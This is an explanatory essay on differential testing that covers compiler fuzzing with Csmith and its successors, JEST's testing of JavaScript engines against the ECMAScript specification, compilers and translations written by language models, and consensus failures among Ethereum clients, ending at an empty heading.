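The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading through a null pointer. If a program does any of these, the standard places no requirements on the result. The standard also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. For these, the compiler may choose among several options and need not choose the same one each time.

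Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, in *CSMITHEDGE*, show how undefined behaviour causes a false alarm:

```c
void foo(int32_t x) {
    if (x*x < 0) printf("Overflow!\n");
}
```

Suppose a line of C prints a message if the square of x is negative. If x is 1,000,000, its square is too large for a 32-bit integer. Without optimisation, GCC 7.5.0 and LLVM 11 produce code in which the result wraps round to −727,379,968, so the program prints the message. At optimisation level 2 or higher, it prints nothing. Signed integer overflow is undefined in C, so the optimiser may assume it never happens. Without overflow, a square is never negative, so the optimiser can delete the whole line. Both translations are correct, but a tester who compared them would see a disagreement.

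Csmith prevents this by putting arithmetic that might overflow inside a "safe math" wrapper. In simplified form, the wrapper for multiplication is:

```c
int32_t safe_mul(int32_t a, int32_t b) {
    return would_overflow(a, b) ? a : a * b;
}
```

If the multiplication would overflow, the wrapper returns its first argument. If the program uses `safe_mul(x, x)` in place of `x*x`, the result is 1,000,000 when `x` is 1,000,000, and a correctly compiled program prints nothing at any optimisation level.

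Csmith avoids other hazards by analysing the program as it writes it. If `func` changes `p`, the value of `p + func()` can depend on which side the program evaluates first. Csmith therefore records which variables each piece of code may read or write, and discards a new piece that conflicts with the code around it. It also tracks pointers through the whole program, because no portable run-time check can detect whether a pointer refers to a local variable that no longer exists.

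The standard lets each compiler define another 114 kinds of behaviour for itself, such as how many bits an integer has. Yang and colleagues thought it impossible to write realistic C that does not depend on any of these choices, so they compared only compilers that make the same choices.

Reducing a test program can also introduce undefined behaviour. If a script deletes the line that initialises a variable, for example, the compilers may still disagree on the shorter program, but only because it is now invalid. The automatic reducers available in 2011 introduced undefined behaviour so often that Yang and colleagues had to rely on compiler warnings, checking tools and manual work.

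In at least one case the C standard was at fault. It did not list the remainder of the smallest integer divided by −1 as undefined, but most compilers already treated it as such, and the next edition made it explicitly undefined.

### What the precautions leave untested

The first version of Csmith did not generate strings, fractional numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. The checks it wraps around arithmetic also keep some code patterns out of the test programs. An optimisation that looks for a bare `x*x` may never run if every multiplication is inside a check.

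Compilers eventually become "immune" to a generator, as Even-Mendoza and colleagues put it. The generator stops finding bugs when its biases keep its programs from exercising the faulty code. In 2019 John Regehr, whose group at the University of Utah built Csmith, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight without a crash or miscompilation. LLVM could still have bugs, however. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that other techniques had already found many bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith seemed to have run out of them.

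Even-Mendoza and colleagues therefore built CsmithEdge, which sometimes skips Csmith's precautions and removes wrappers that turn out to be unnecessary. Some of its programs are invalid as a result, but checking every program for undefined behaviour is slow, so by default it checks only those on which compilers disagree. These changes cut the output from about 346 usable programs an hour to 215. CsmithEdge also found seven new miscompilation bugs, five in GCC and one each in LLVM and Microsoft's compiler, while intensive testing with ordinary Csmith found none in the same compilers.

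Regehr's group also wrote a second generator, YARPGen, which predicts the number each program should print. It can therefore detect a mistake that every compiler shares, provided its prediction is right. In *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr report 122 bugs found with a later version. The industry project RISE runs Csmith and YARPGen continuously against GCC.

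### The bugs, and what happened when compilers voted

Yang and colleagues concentrated on GCC and LLVM, the two most widely used open-source C compilers, because their developers fixed bugs quickly. A compiler has a front end, which reads the source code, a middle end, which improves an internal version of the program, and a back end, which produces instructions for a particular processor. The reported bugs were distributed as follows:

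| Compiler | All bugs | Wrong code | Crashes | Front end | Middle end | Back end | Stage unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 79 | 29 | 50 | 0 | 49 | 17 | 13 |
| LLVM | 202 | 66 | 136 | 10 | 75 | 74 | 43 |

GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until they fix the bug. Some of the bugs also affected ordinary software. At least eight times, application developers independently reported a miscompilation that Csmith had already found.

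The most common cause was an optimisation with a faulty safety check. A compiler can shorten "x equals 0 or x is less than 5" to "x is less than 5", because 0 is less than 5. LLVM wrongly applied the same shortcut to "x equals 0 or x is less than −3", because its check compared 0 with −3 as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a very large positive number. The shortened condition was false for x = 0, when it should have been true.

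When three or more compilers disagreed, Yang and colleagues used the majority output to identify which were wrong, then confirmed this by hand. They never found the majority wrong, and never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. Since none of the 95 wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM led to such a match, the rule of three over n from the first section suggests that fewer than about 3% of similar bugs would. That estimate treats the bugs as a random sample and cannot include mistakes common to every compiler. But if shared mistakes were frequent, some should have affected two compilers and not the rest.

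### Why the compilers did not fail alike

Regehr had half expected different compilers to share errors, because compiler writers learn from the same textbooks and papers. A subtle flaw in a well-known description of an algorithm could have ended up in every compiler whose developers followed it. He found no example of this, whereas Knight and Leveson's students had made several mistakes in common.

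Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the compilers' internal representations, the forms into which they convert a program before optimising it. GCC and LLVM use different representations, so their developers solve different detailed problems even when they implement the same optimisation. Regehr guessed that more of the difficulty in the launch interceptor lay in the rules of the specification itself, where people are more likely to make similar mistakes.

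The distribution of bugs fits this explanation but limits how far the result extends. Csmith deliberately targets the middle end, and only 10 of the 281 bugs were definitely in a front end, where a misreading of the C standard would usually cause errors. The generator also avoids the standard's most ambiguous parts, because a disagreement there does not prove that a compiler is wrong. Csmith therefore gives strong evidence that optimisers rarely fail in the same way, but its tests had little chance of exposing shared misreadings of the standard. Regehr acknowledged that compilers might share errors in difficult, rarely used features such as floating-point rounding modes, which Csmith does not test.

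Shared code is a more obvious risk. Many C++ compilers use a front end from EDG, which Regehr thought could lead to correlated failures. He was not very worried, because the front end has a good reputation and enough compilers don't use it. Comparing two optimisation levels of one compiler has the same problem. Both levels use the same front end, so if it misinterprets a program, they usually produce the same wrong answer.

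CompCert, a C compiler whose developers have proved much of it correct, supports the idea that the parts a proof does not cover are a separate source of bugs. Csmith found six miscompilation bugs in its unproved front-end code. Two other bugs came from a gap in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit a number to the 16 bits available for it. The proof could not reveal this gap because it relied on that description. Yang and colleagues found no errors in the proved middle end, though they had found middle-end errors in every other compiler they tested. After fixes, six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no further miscompilation.

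### Test programs from language models

A language model can write C in many styles without a hand-written generator, but many of its programs are invalid. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) reports that only 37% of the C programs from an earlier tool, Fuzz4All, were valid for GCC, compared with 99.96% from Csmith. An invalid program can still expose a compiler crash, but if compilers disagree about its output, that isn't evidence of a bug. Neither Fuzz4All nor the similar tool WhiteFox had found any miscompilations in a C compiler.

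Ni and Li's tool, LegoFuzz, uses the model only once, to build a stock of functions. For $394, a small OpenAI model rewrote functions from open-source projects such as Linux, and about 553,000 passed the checks. LegoFuzz runs each function on random inputs, discards any input that triggers undefined behaviour, and records the values of variables for the remaining inputs. It can then join functions without changing the result. For example, if a variable is always 1 at some point in one function and another function is known to return 2, LegoFuzz can replace the variable with a call to that other function, minus 1.

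The combined programs exposed 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, of which 30 were miscompilations and eight had also been reported by others. One bug dated back to at least 2006, so years of testing with Csmith had not found it. The functions exposed no bugs on their own, although compiling 10,000 of them ran a third of GCC's code.

Coverage, the share of a compiler's code that tests run, is a weak guide to how many bugs a generator will find. In 2011, adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own tests raised line coverage by less than half a percentage point, even though Csmith was finding bugs that those tests had missed. This is a reason for caution about tools that aim mainly to increase coverage. *GapForge* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives a language model the lines no test has reached and the code around them, and asks what program and compiler settings would reach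 them. In 72 hours the tool covered more of GCC and LLVM than eight competitors, including Csmith and LegoFuzz, and it found 12 failures, four of them miscompilations.

Language models can also write the generator. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, had AI agents write one for ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level compiler for graphics chips, without reading any of its code. The agents chose instruction sequences that avoid undefined behaviour and changed the generator after each discovery so it would not keep finding the same bug. After three days Lebar had found 40 miscompiled programs, and a week later about 80, though some probably had the same cause.

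Lebar then asked agents to look for bugs by reading LLVM's source code, without running anything. They reported hundreds within hours, at a cost of more than $10,000. Some reports were wrong, and the bugs were less serious on average than those found with the generator, where every disagreement was a demonstrable miscompilation. But one of the first 30 or so that Lebar examined could silently corrupt data in programs that run several tasks at once, and it would have been very hard to find by random testing.

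### A compiler written by language models

In February 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler that 16 of its Claude agents had written in two weeks for just under $20,000. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the agents used GCC as a reference implementation. To find out why the Linux kernel would not run, they compiled most of its files with GCC and a random selection with their own compiler. If the kernel then worked, the problem was not in the files their compiler had handled. The finished compiler could build Linux and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

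The compiler did worse on random programs, miscompiling 14 of 101 from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen (Regehr, 2026). Regehr reduced the failing programs and gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and LLVM for reference. After 11 fixes, the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 new programs from each generator, which puts its remaining failure rate on programs of these kinds below about 15 in a million. Codex made a serious mistake only once, when a poorly reduced program contained undefined behaviour and there was no real bug to fix.

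Most of the 11 bugs were mistakes a programmer might make by not reading the standard closely, such as mishandling the conversion between signed and unsigned numbers. Regehr did not think his group had ever found any like them in GCC. Comparison with GCC worked well because its developers had dealt with such mistakes long ago. Two compilers written by language models might be a worse pair. Regehr had thought that separate authors were most likely to share surface mistakes like these, and he notes that the models' training data includes many C compilers. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, who called Claude's version a "competent textbook implementation".

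Csmith cannot find every weakness in an LLM-generated compiler. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones found that one such compiler handled correct C well but was very poor at detecting semantic errors in incorrect C, probably because published code contains few such errors for a model to learn from. Csmith generates only valid programs, so it never tests error detection. Jones also found an optimisation that appeared to do nothing. Comparing outputs cannot reveal this problem either, because the compiled program still gives the right answer, only more slowly.

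Similar problems affect tools that use language models to translate C into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The original C program can serve as the reference for its translation. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) found defective translations among the released outputs of all eleven systems it examined, and 86 of these translations had passed the systems' own checks. For one system, VERT, a verification tool had reported 90 successful checks, but none of them reached the line that tests whether the translation is correct.

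## JavaScript: when most engines disagree with the specification

Yang and colleagues treated the C standard as the authority, so if two compilers disagreed about a valid program, at least one of them was wrong. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, also has a standard, but the committee that wrote it settled parts of it by looking at what existing implementations did. Ryu and Park (2024), in *JavaScript Language Design and Implementation in Tandem*, retell a story from the committee's early meetings. When somebody asked about an obscure case and the developers of the two competing implementations were unsure of the answer, each tested their own implementation, and if the results matched, that behavior became the rule.

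TC39, the committee responsible for the JavaScript standard, ECMAScript, has published a new edition every year since 2015. The first edition had 95 pages and the 2023 edition had 827. JavaScript engines, the programs that run the language, change just as quickly, so an error can be in either an engine or the standard. In *JEST*, Park, An and colleagues (2021) describe a tool that tests both together by turning the standard into a program and comparing it with the engines as one more implementation. They call this N+1-version differential testing, for N engines and one standard.

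### Turning the standard into a program

The ECMAScript specification defines JavaScript's operations as numbered steps in stilted English. Park noticed in 2019 that the sentences follow recurring patterns, and a translator called JISET uses these patterns to convert the specification into an interpreter. For instance, it turns "Let array be ! ArrayCreate(0)" into a line of code that calls ArrayCreate and stores the result. The interpreter runs a JavaScript program exactly as the specification prescribes, even where the specification is mistaken.

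The researchers first tried this on the 2019 edition, using Test262, the committee's official test collection. Of 18,064 applicable tests, 1,709 failed. Nine errors in the standard caused all of these failures, and the committee had not known about four of them.

JEST adds test generation and a comparison with real engines:

1. Write seed programs. JEST goes through the grammar in the standard and writes very short programs that use each construct. In about ten seconds it produced 1,125 programs, which together covered 98% of the grammar. It then dropped about half of them because they did not exercise any further part of the standard.

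2. Alter the programs to reach more of the text. JEST did this for 100 hours. The rule for the comparison `==`, for example, begins by checking whether both values have the same type. If every program so far compares two values of one type, as `true == false` does, JEST can replace `true` with 42, and the interpreter then takes the other branch.

3. Add assertions. JEST runs each program on the interpreter, records the final state, and adds checks for it. The program `var x = 1 + 2` gets a check that `x` is 3. Other checks cover exceptions and the order in which an object lists its properties.

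4. Run the tests on real engines. Park and colleagues used V8, which Google develops for Chrome, Oracle's GraalJS, the small engine QuickJS, and Moddable XS, which is meant for microcontrollers. If only one or two engines fail a test, the tester suspects those engines. If three or four fail, the tester suspects the standard.

A full run produced 1,700 programs that averaged two lines before JEST added the assertions. They covered 88% of the steps in the relevant part of the standard. Test262 covers 92% of the same steps with 16,251 tests that average 50 lines.

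### Comparing 42 with an object

One of the bugs in the 2020 edition affects programs like this:

```js
var item = { valueOf: () => { throw "no number"; } };
var same = (42 == item);
```

To compare a number with an object, JavaScript first converts the object to a simple value, here by calling its `valueOf` function. In this program, `valueOf` throws an exception, meaning it stops and reports an error. A programmer would expect the exception to end the comparison too, as it does in the engines.

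ECMAScript puts a question mark before every call that might throw an exception, meaning that if the call throws, the algorithm stops there and passes the exception on. In the rule for `==`, the question mark was missing from both steps that convert an object. Read literally, the rule ignores the exception and returns `false`. JEST's interpreter follows the literal reading, so JEST adds an assertion that `same` is `false`. The assertion fails on the engines because they throw the exception, so JEST flags a possible error in the standard.

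The next task is to find the faulty clause, since even a two-line program makes the interpreter run many steps of the standard. JEST records which steps each test used. A faulty step should turn up in many failing tests and few passing ones, so each step gets the score

(failing tests that used it) − (passing tests that used it) / (all passing tests + 1).

Suppose three tests fail and 97 pass. If all three failing tests and one passing test used the conversion step in `==`, that step scores 3 − 1/98, or 2.99. All three failing tests also used the step that stores a value in a variable, but 90 passing tests did too, so it scores 3 − 90/98, or 2.08. A step used in only two failing tests cannot score more than 2, so the conversion step ranks first.

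JEST gives each rule the score of its highest-scoring step, and a person reads the rules from highest score to lowest. The right rule ranked about third on average. The method works less well when few tests fail, and in one case the right rule ranked only 21st.

### The 71 bugs

Park and colleagues repeated the test generation ten times and found 44 bugs in the engines and 27 in the standard. They checked by hand whether each bug was in an engine or the standard, and the committee and the engines' developers confirmed all of them.

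| Engines that failed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine bugs | 38 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification bugs | 0 | 0 | 10 | 17 |

Moddable XS had 20 of the engine bugs, GraalJS 16, QuickJS six and V8 two. In GraalJS, for example, applying the operator `++` to an undefined value crashed the engine with an internal error that the JavaScript program could not catch. GraalJS's developers already ran Test262 and two other test suites after every change, but these had missed many of the bugs. JEST could also miss bugs, because it used V8 to filter out programs with invalid syntax. If V8 wrongly rejected a program, the other engines never ran it.

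The 27 specification bugs come from only six causes:

| Cause | Bugs | Days in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order of a function's properties | 12 | 429 |
| No `name` property on anonymous functions | 8 | 1,776 |
| Misspelt variable in the rules for `x++` and similar operations | 4 | 209 |
| Wrong kind of object in the rule for `for`–`in` loops | 1 | 926 |
| Exception ignored in `==` | 1 | 1,793 |
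| Exception ignored when creating an object | 1 | not yet fixed |

TC39 had already found and fixed all but the last of these in its draft of the next edition. They are a useful test of JEST because the committee had reached the same conclusions without it. But six causes are a small sample. Even if going by the majority of engines gave the wrong answer 39% of the time, it would still give six right answers in a row one time in 20.

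The last four causes, which account for seven bugs, are mistakes in the specification however it is read. The rule for `x++`, which adds one to a variable, stored the old value under one name and looked it up under another, so the interpreter could not run it. As specified, a loop over the properties of an empty object raised an error. The engines agreed on such programs because their developers understood the intended behavior.

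Some of these mistakes can be found without comparing engines. In November 2022 TC39 adopted successors to JISET and a related tool, which now check every proposed change to the standard and run new tests on an interpreter extracted from its text. Ryu and Park give the example of an error in the rule for rounding numbers, which converted its input `x` to a number `n` but still used `x` in two later steps. An automatic check can report this because `x` might be a piece of text, which those steps cannot compare with a number.

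The other 20 specification bugs are harder to call mistakes. The rules on the order of a function's properties and on the `name` property were clear enough to implement, and V8 had implemented them. In both of the bugs that JEST found in V8, V8 had followed the standard.

### Whether the text or the engines should change

The `name` property shows how such a disagreement gets settled. Programmers often write functions without a name, and under the 2015 edition these anonymous functions had no `name` property of their own. The rule was deliberate. *Initialize function expression name*, an entry in the TC39 committee's bug tracker, quotes it in answer to a question about whether the name should be an empty string.

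Most engines gave these functions a `name` property anyway, containing an empty string. Ecma International's *March 24, 2015 Meeting Notes* (2015) record a committee member pointing out, shortly before the edition was final, that every function in Chrome had the property. In the same discussion, another member reported that comments would not load on cheezburger.com because a function's name had changed from an empty string to a non-empty one. Problems like this help explain why engine developers are cautious about such details.

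*Proxy revocation function should be anonymous*, a Firefox bug report by anba, pointed out that Firefox's engine and most others did not follow this rule in the standard. Jason Orendorff, who was responsible for the fix, thought complying would not be very hard, but called it "a bad idea to move away from a strong consensus behavior" and argued that the standard should change instead. He closed the report and promised to reopen it if TC39 kept the rule and V8 changed.

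TC39 (2019) put the question on its June agenda under web compatibility, and *June 2019* (2019), a summary of the meeting, lists the change as agreed. Firefox soon implemented the new text, according to anba's *Set "name" property for all anonymous functions*. The same change also fixed the order of a function's properties. ExE Boss (2020) then proposed that order for a related web standard because it matched "web reality", or at least Firefox's behavior.

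So the majority gave the specification's writers a reason to change a rule they had chosen, not evidence that they had made a slip. Following the majority is sensible for a standard whose main purpose is to make web pages behave alike in every browser, since a rule that most browsers ignore does not help with that. It would make no sense for a nuclear reactor's protection system, which still needs a shutdown condition even if three out of four programs leave it out.

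### How independent the engines are

The four JavaScript engines do not interpret the specification independently. V8's developers have justified changes partly by what rival browsers do. In two changes to function names, adamk cited Firefox and Edge as well as the standard (*Function constructor-created functions should be named "anonymous"*), and arv also cited Firefox (*Function.prototype.name should be the empty string*). Orendorff's promise to reopen the bug report if V8 changed also suggests that the engines influence one another.

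The engines also share tests. According to *ECMAScript* (2023), a history of the standard, Test262 grew out of a Microsoft test suite and one that Google had written for V8. Researchers who built a formal version of the standard later found several errors in Test262. GraalJS's developers also run V8's own tests. If a test's expected result is wrong, every team that relies on the test has a reason to adopt the same mistake.

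Copying matters because the argument that the standard is wrong depends on it being unlikely that all the engines are wrong. Suppose 1% of the standard's rules are wrong, and all four engines depart from those rules. Suppose also that each engine gets a correct rule wrong 5% of the time. If the teams work independently, the chance that a rule is correct and all four engines get it wrong is 0.99 × 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. When all four engines disagree with the text, the odds are therefore about 1,600 to 1 that the text is wrong.

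If three teams always copy the fourth, all four engines are wrong together 5% of the time, and the odds are 5 to 1 that the engines are at fault. If they copy it on only one rule in 50, the odds that the specification is at fault are about 10 to 1, down from 1,600 to 1 with no copying.

A tester has to judge which of these situations applies from the specification's text and the engines' history, because counting engines cannot settle it. If a literal reading would break ordinary programs, as with `x++`, the text is wrong no matter how many engines agree. If the text is coherent, the tester needs to find out why the engines differ from it, and can often find the reason in discussions such as the one about Firefox. When several teams have copied an early engine, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that engine's behavior alone. The committee may still adopt that engine's behavior because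 web pages have come to depend on it.

The interpreter that JISET extracts from the standard is particularly useful in these comparisons because it keeps the standard's obvious slips. Somebody translating the rule for `==` by hand might add the missing question mark without noticing. *A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics* (2024) describes a hand translation of the part of the standard on searching text for patterns. In thousands of random tests, the translation never disagreed with Irregexp, V8's component for this task. This is good evidence that Irregexp follows the standard, but weaker evidence that the standard contains no slips, since an experienced reader may correct them automatically.

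### When the standard has no answer

A standard can also leave a case open, and then no number of implementations can show which behaviour is right. *SmartOracle* (2026) compares JavaScript engines with the help of language models, and it addresses one version of this problem by assigning one of its agents to reject differences that the standard permits.

*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, the study of mobile-network protocols described earlier, distinguishes gaps, where the text has no rule for a valid message, from forks, where the text allows two or more incompatible responses. Two experts checked 157 of the proposed cases against the standards, and both accepted 145 (105 forks and 40 gaps). The study confirmed 60 differences in behaviour between two base-station programs, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN.

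One of the 60 comes from the missing rule for inactive sessions. The network can send a command to close some of a phone's data sessions, and in live use the list routinely includes an inactive one. OpenAirInterface skips that entry and closes the others, but srsRAN rejects the whole command and drops the phone's entire connection. An attacker who can insert one invalid session number could therefore make a routine command disconnect the phone, but only on a network that uses srsRAN.

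Neither program violates the specification, and a third would not show that either is wrong. The researchers found a similar case in the internet's domain name system, where a server must increase a serial number whenever it updates its records. After an update with three changes, the servers BIND and Knot raised the number by one, while Technitium raised it by three. The standard allows any increase, so the two-to-one majority is not evidence that Technitium is wrong. Removing the difference would require changing the standard to specify one rule.

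A specification's author may also decide against the majority of implementations. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, used an AI assistant to build five versions of a drawing program from one shared specification. Three of the four desktop versions erased a colour's cyan, magenta and yellow values when the user set black to 100%. The fourth kept them so that the user could get the colour back, and Hickey added that behaviour to the specification. Hickey concedes that versions written by AI share what the model learned in training, so they are less independent than versions written by separate human teams.

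### Seven translations of one C program

The WFDB-x project, from late 2026, used a program as its reference instead of a document. WFDB is a format for heart recordings and other medical signals, and its original C software dates back to 1983. *WFDB-x* (Sameni, 2026) describes new versions of that software in Python, C++, Rust, Julia, R, MATLAB/Octave and Kotlin. All seven had to reproduce the C programs' output byte for byte, apart from documented exceptions.

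Sameni tested them on random recordings, with randomly chosen tools and options, and examined every difference. The new versions were at fault when only some of the seven differed from the C programs, and the C code was at fault when all seven agreed with each other and differed from it. The C code read memory before storing anything there, read memory it had already released, or computed numbers too large for the space available.

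The seven versions were far from independent, so this is not simply JEST's inference with a stronger majority. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the initial code for all of them in 15 days under Sameni's direction. It translated the C source file by file and kept the original function names. It wrote the Python version first and used its structure as a template for the other six. For later changes, a separate copy of the model worked on each language, but all the copies followed the same written instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and several human experts reviewed the result.

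The comparison exposed faults in the C code mainly because the languages differ. When a C program reads memory it hasn't initialized, it gets whatever is already there. A Python or Rust translation normally can't do this, so it returns something else. One good translation into a memory-safe language might have revealed many of the same faults. The other versions mostly helped to rule out a mistake in any one translation.

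Seven matching answers would be poor evidence against C if the model had misunderstood the original code, because it could have made the same mistake in every language. Sameni could tell such a mistake from a bug in C only by investigating each difference. Sameni also bases the case for WFDB-x's reliability on its agreement with C, which people wrote long before, rather than on the seven versions' agreement with each other.

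A faithful translation also copies the original's mistakes. WFDB files contain annotations, which mark events such as heartbeats. If a user writes annotations for times 5, 0 and then 3, the C software can save the first and silently lose the other two. WFDB-x normally keeps all three, because Sameni and collaborators examined how the C code behaved and decided to change it. But in WFDB-x's legacy mode, which reproduces the original behaviour, all seven versions lose the same annotations as the C program, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error.

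## Ethereum: when most implementations share the mistake

The programs that run the Ethereum network have to agree exactly, whereas two browsers can disagree about a JavaScript function and both stay in use. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Every few seconds one of them proposes a block of new transactions, and the others recompute the resulting account balances and other data. Several teams write separate programs for this, called clients, from one specification, so that a bug in one does not stop the whole network. A client that computes a different result can no longer validate the others' blocks (van der Wijden, 2021, *FuzzyVM*). It rejects blocks that they accept, and the ledger splits into two chains.

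Ethereum settles such splits by vote. Validators, who have each deposited some of Ethereum's currency (ETH) as a stake, vote on blocks, and a block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have backed it in successive rounds. The effect of a bug therefore depends on how much of the stake belongs to validators running the faulty client. According to Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, incident reports on the client Prysm, a faulty client with more than a third of the network can stop blocks from becoming final, and one with more than two-thirds can make an invalid chain final. If several clients have the same fault, their combined share counts toward these thresholds.

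### Holesky: three clients out of five

Each computer on the network runs an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which handles the votes. On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, a test network for rehearsing changes. Under Pectra, execution clients had to find new validators' deposits themselves by watching the deposit contract, a program at a fixed address on the chain. That address differs between networks, and Holesky's is the digits 42 repeated twenty times.

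Beiko and Havel (2025), in *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem*, report that three of the five execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for deposits. Besu fell back on the main network's address, and Geth had none set. When a block containing a deposit arrived, these three clients did not find the deposit. Erigon and Reth found it and rejected the block. An error message in the post-mortem shows that the block carried the standard fingerprint of an empty deposit list, which did not match the fingerprint that the rejecting client computed.

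According to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* (2025), the shared failure began with an omission in EIP-6110, the specification for the new rule. It gave the deposit address only for the main network. The Besu team also found that nothing checked whether the clients' settings matched. Besu and Geth handled the missing address differently, but both missed the deposit, so they produced the same wrong output.

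Most of the network followed them. In Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025), Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation says only about 10% of the stake was on the valid chain three days after the split. EtherWorld's *Highlights of Ethereum's All Core Devs Meeting ACDE 206* reports that nearly 90% of validators were on the wrong chain.

The three teams soon corrected the address, but they could not undo the votes. Sigma Prime, which develops the consensus client Lighthouse, describes the effect in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*. A consensus client that is catching up does not check transactions. It follows the chain with the most votes and ignores any chain that leaves out the latest "justified" checkpoint, which is one step short of final. The invalid block was already part of such a checkpoint, so even though Lighthouse had no fault in its deposit settings,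 it could not get onto the valid chain until its developers added a way to reject the block by hand.

Validators who had voted for the wrong chain could not easily switch either. Ethereum punishes contradictory votes by "slashing", which takes part of a validator's stake and removes the validator from the network, and the software has safeguards to prevent such votes. Two days after the split, the valid chain was producing only 4 to 8 of the 32 blocks expected in each epoch (about six minutes), according to *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes*. On 28 February developers asked operators to disable the safeguards at the same time and accept the slashing, but too few validators joined the valid chain. The chain gained support gradually and became final again on 10 March, two weeks after the split.

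Holesky never became fully useful again. So many validators were waiting to leave that Beiko (2025), in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates*, estimated the exit queue would take about a year to clear. The estimate in the post-mortem was a year and a half. Developers launched a new test network, Hoodi, to replace Holesky.

The disagreement was obvious almost at once. Users began reporting invalid blocks at 22:04 UTC, an error from Lighthouse followed a minute later, and by 22:07 someone had confirmed that Erigon was also rejecting blocks. Developers knew the cause within an hour. Comparing the clients had exposed the fault, but Ethereum also uses their agreement as a vote, and most of them were wrong. Running one deposit through all five clients with Holesky's settings before the upgrade would have revealed the same disagreement without any damage.

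Under JEST's rule, a tester suspects the specification when most implementations depart from it. Here, that rule would have led the tester to a real gap in EIP-6110. But following the majority would still have been wrong, because the contract's address on Holesky was a fact that did not depend on which address most implementations used.

The developers' main remedy is to compare settings before an upgrade. A new command, `eth_config`, makes a client report its configuration, so that an incompatible configuration causes an early error. In the Ethereum Foundation's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, the Besu team also recommends that clients stop when a value is missing instead of using a default.

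### Prysm: a fault that stayed in one client

On 4 December 2025, nearly all computers running the consensus client Prysm on Ethereum's main network became overloaded. They had received votes from computers that were out of sync with the rest of the network, and Prysm rebuilt old versions of the ledger to check those votes, sometimes hundreds of times at once. Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and participation fell to 75%.

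That was still above two-thirds. Offchain Labs credits client diversity with preventing any noticeable effect on Ethereum users. The other clients did not have the bug and kept running while people running Prysm changed a setting.

Similar votes had caused more trouble in May 2023, when they overloaded Prysm and another client, Teku. Prysm had only about a third of the network, but participation fell as low as 31%, and blocks twice stopped becoming final, first for four epochs and then for nine. Lighthouse stayed up because its developers had chosen to discard such votes. That choice would have been worse if the chain had really split, but this time the difference in design helped the network recover without intervention.

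Both were failures to respond in time. These are less dangerous than a shared wrong result, because overloaded clients do not vote for an invalid chain. Client diversity can also shrink after an incident. Offchain Labs warned that Lighthouse might have more than 56% of the network after the December failure, not far below the share at which a Lighthouse bug could finalize an invalid chain.

### Fuzzing the clients against each other

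Differential fuzzing is differential testing on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. *Finding Consensus Bugs in Ethereum via Multi-transaction Differential Fuzzing* (Yang, Kim and Chun, 2021) describes Fluffy, a tool that applied this method to Geth and OpenEthereum, the two clients that ran on 98% of Ethereum's computers in 2020.

Earlier fuzzers set up a ledger, ran one transaction and compared the results. This misses bugs that depend on data a client keeps from earlier transactions. For example, a client might represent an empty account as "balance 0" or as "balance 3, deleted", and the two are equivalent until somebody creates a new account at that address. In Geth, the new account could then inherit the deleted account's balance. Fluffy found this bug because it runs sequences of transactions, averaging about nine per test, and compares the ledgers after each one. It ran more than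 350 million transactions in 12 hours. It also found 10 of 11 bugs that the researchers tested it on, most of which others had discovered earlier.

A second new bug in Geth involved a routine that passed on a reference to some data instead of copying it. Geth's developers fixed the bug after a report in July 2020, but many operators did not update. In November a transaction triggered it on the main network, and computers running old versions split off onto a separate chain. The largest provider of access to Ethereum went down, and exchanges including Binance halted trading in ETH. About 30 blocks on the abandoned chain, containing transfers worth $8.6 million, were lost.

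Yang, Kim and Chun thought that if testers compared enough Ethereum clients, it was unlikely that all of them would share a bug, and they knew of no case in which several had. Four years later, three clients produced the same wrong result on Holesky, though comparing them with Erigon or Reth would still have exposed it.

The specification can help a fuzzer choose better inputs. The reference version of Ethereum's consensus rules is a Python program, and some of its rules are implicit. For instance, if a number grows too large, the program raises an error and the block counts as invalid. In *SpecTrum*, Jeong, Dan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the program as 392 explicit conditions, 104 of which had been implicit. They then generated inputs to violate the conditions that the official tests had never violated.

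On these 21,444 inputs, five consensus clients disagreed in 27 distinct ways, and finding 22 of these required the newly explicit conditions. In several cases the client Lodestar had stored 64-bit whole numbers as JavaScript numbers, which cannot represent them all exactly, and so read the largest possible value as zero. Only four of the 27 remained with every check switched on. The other 23 could make a client propose a block that the rest would reject. Jeong and colleagues still counted only disagreements between clients, so a mistake common to all five would not have been among the 27.

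### SPECA: checking each client against the text

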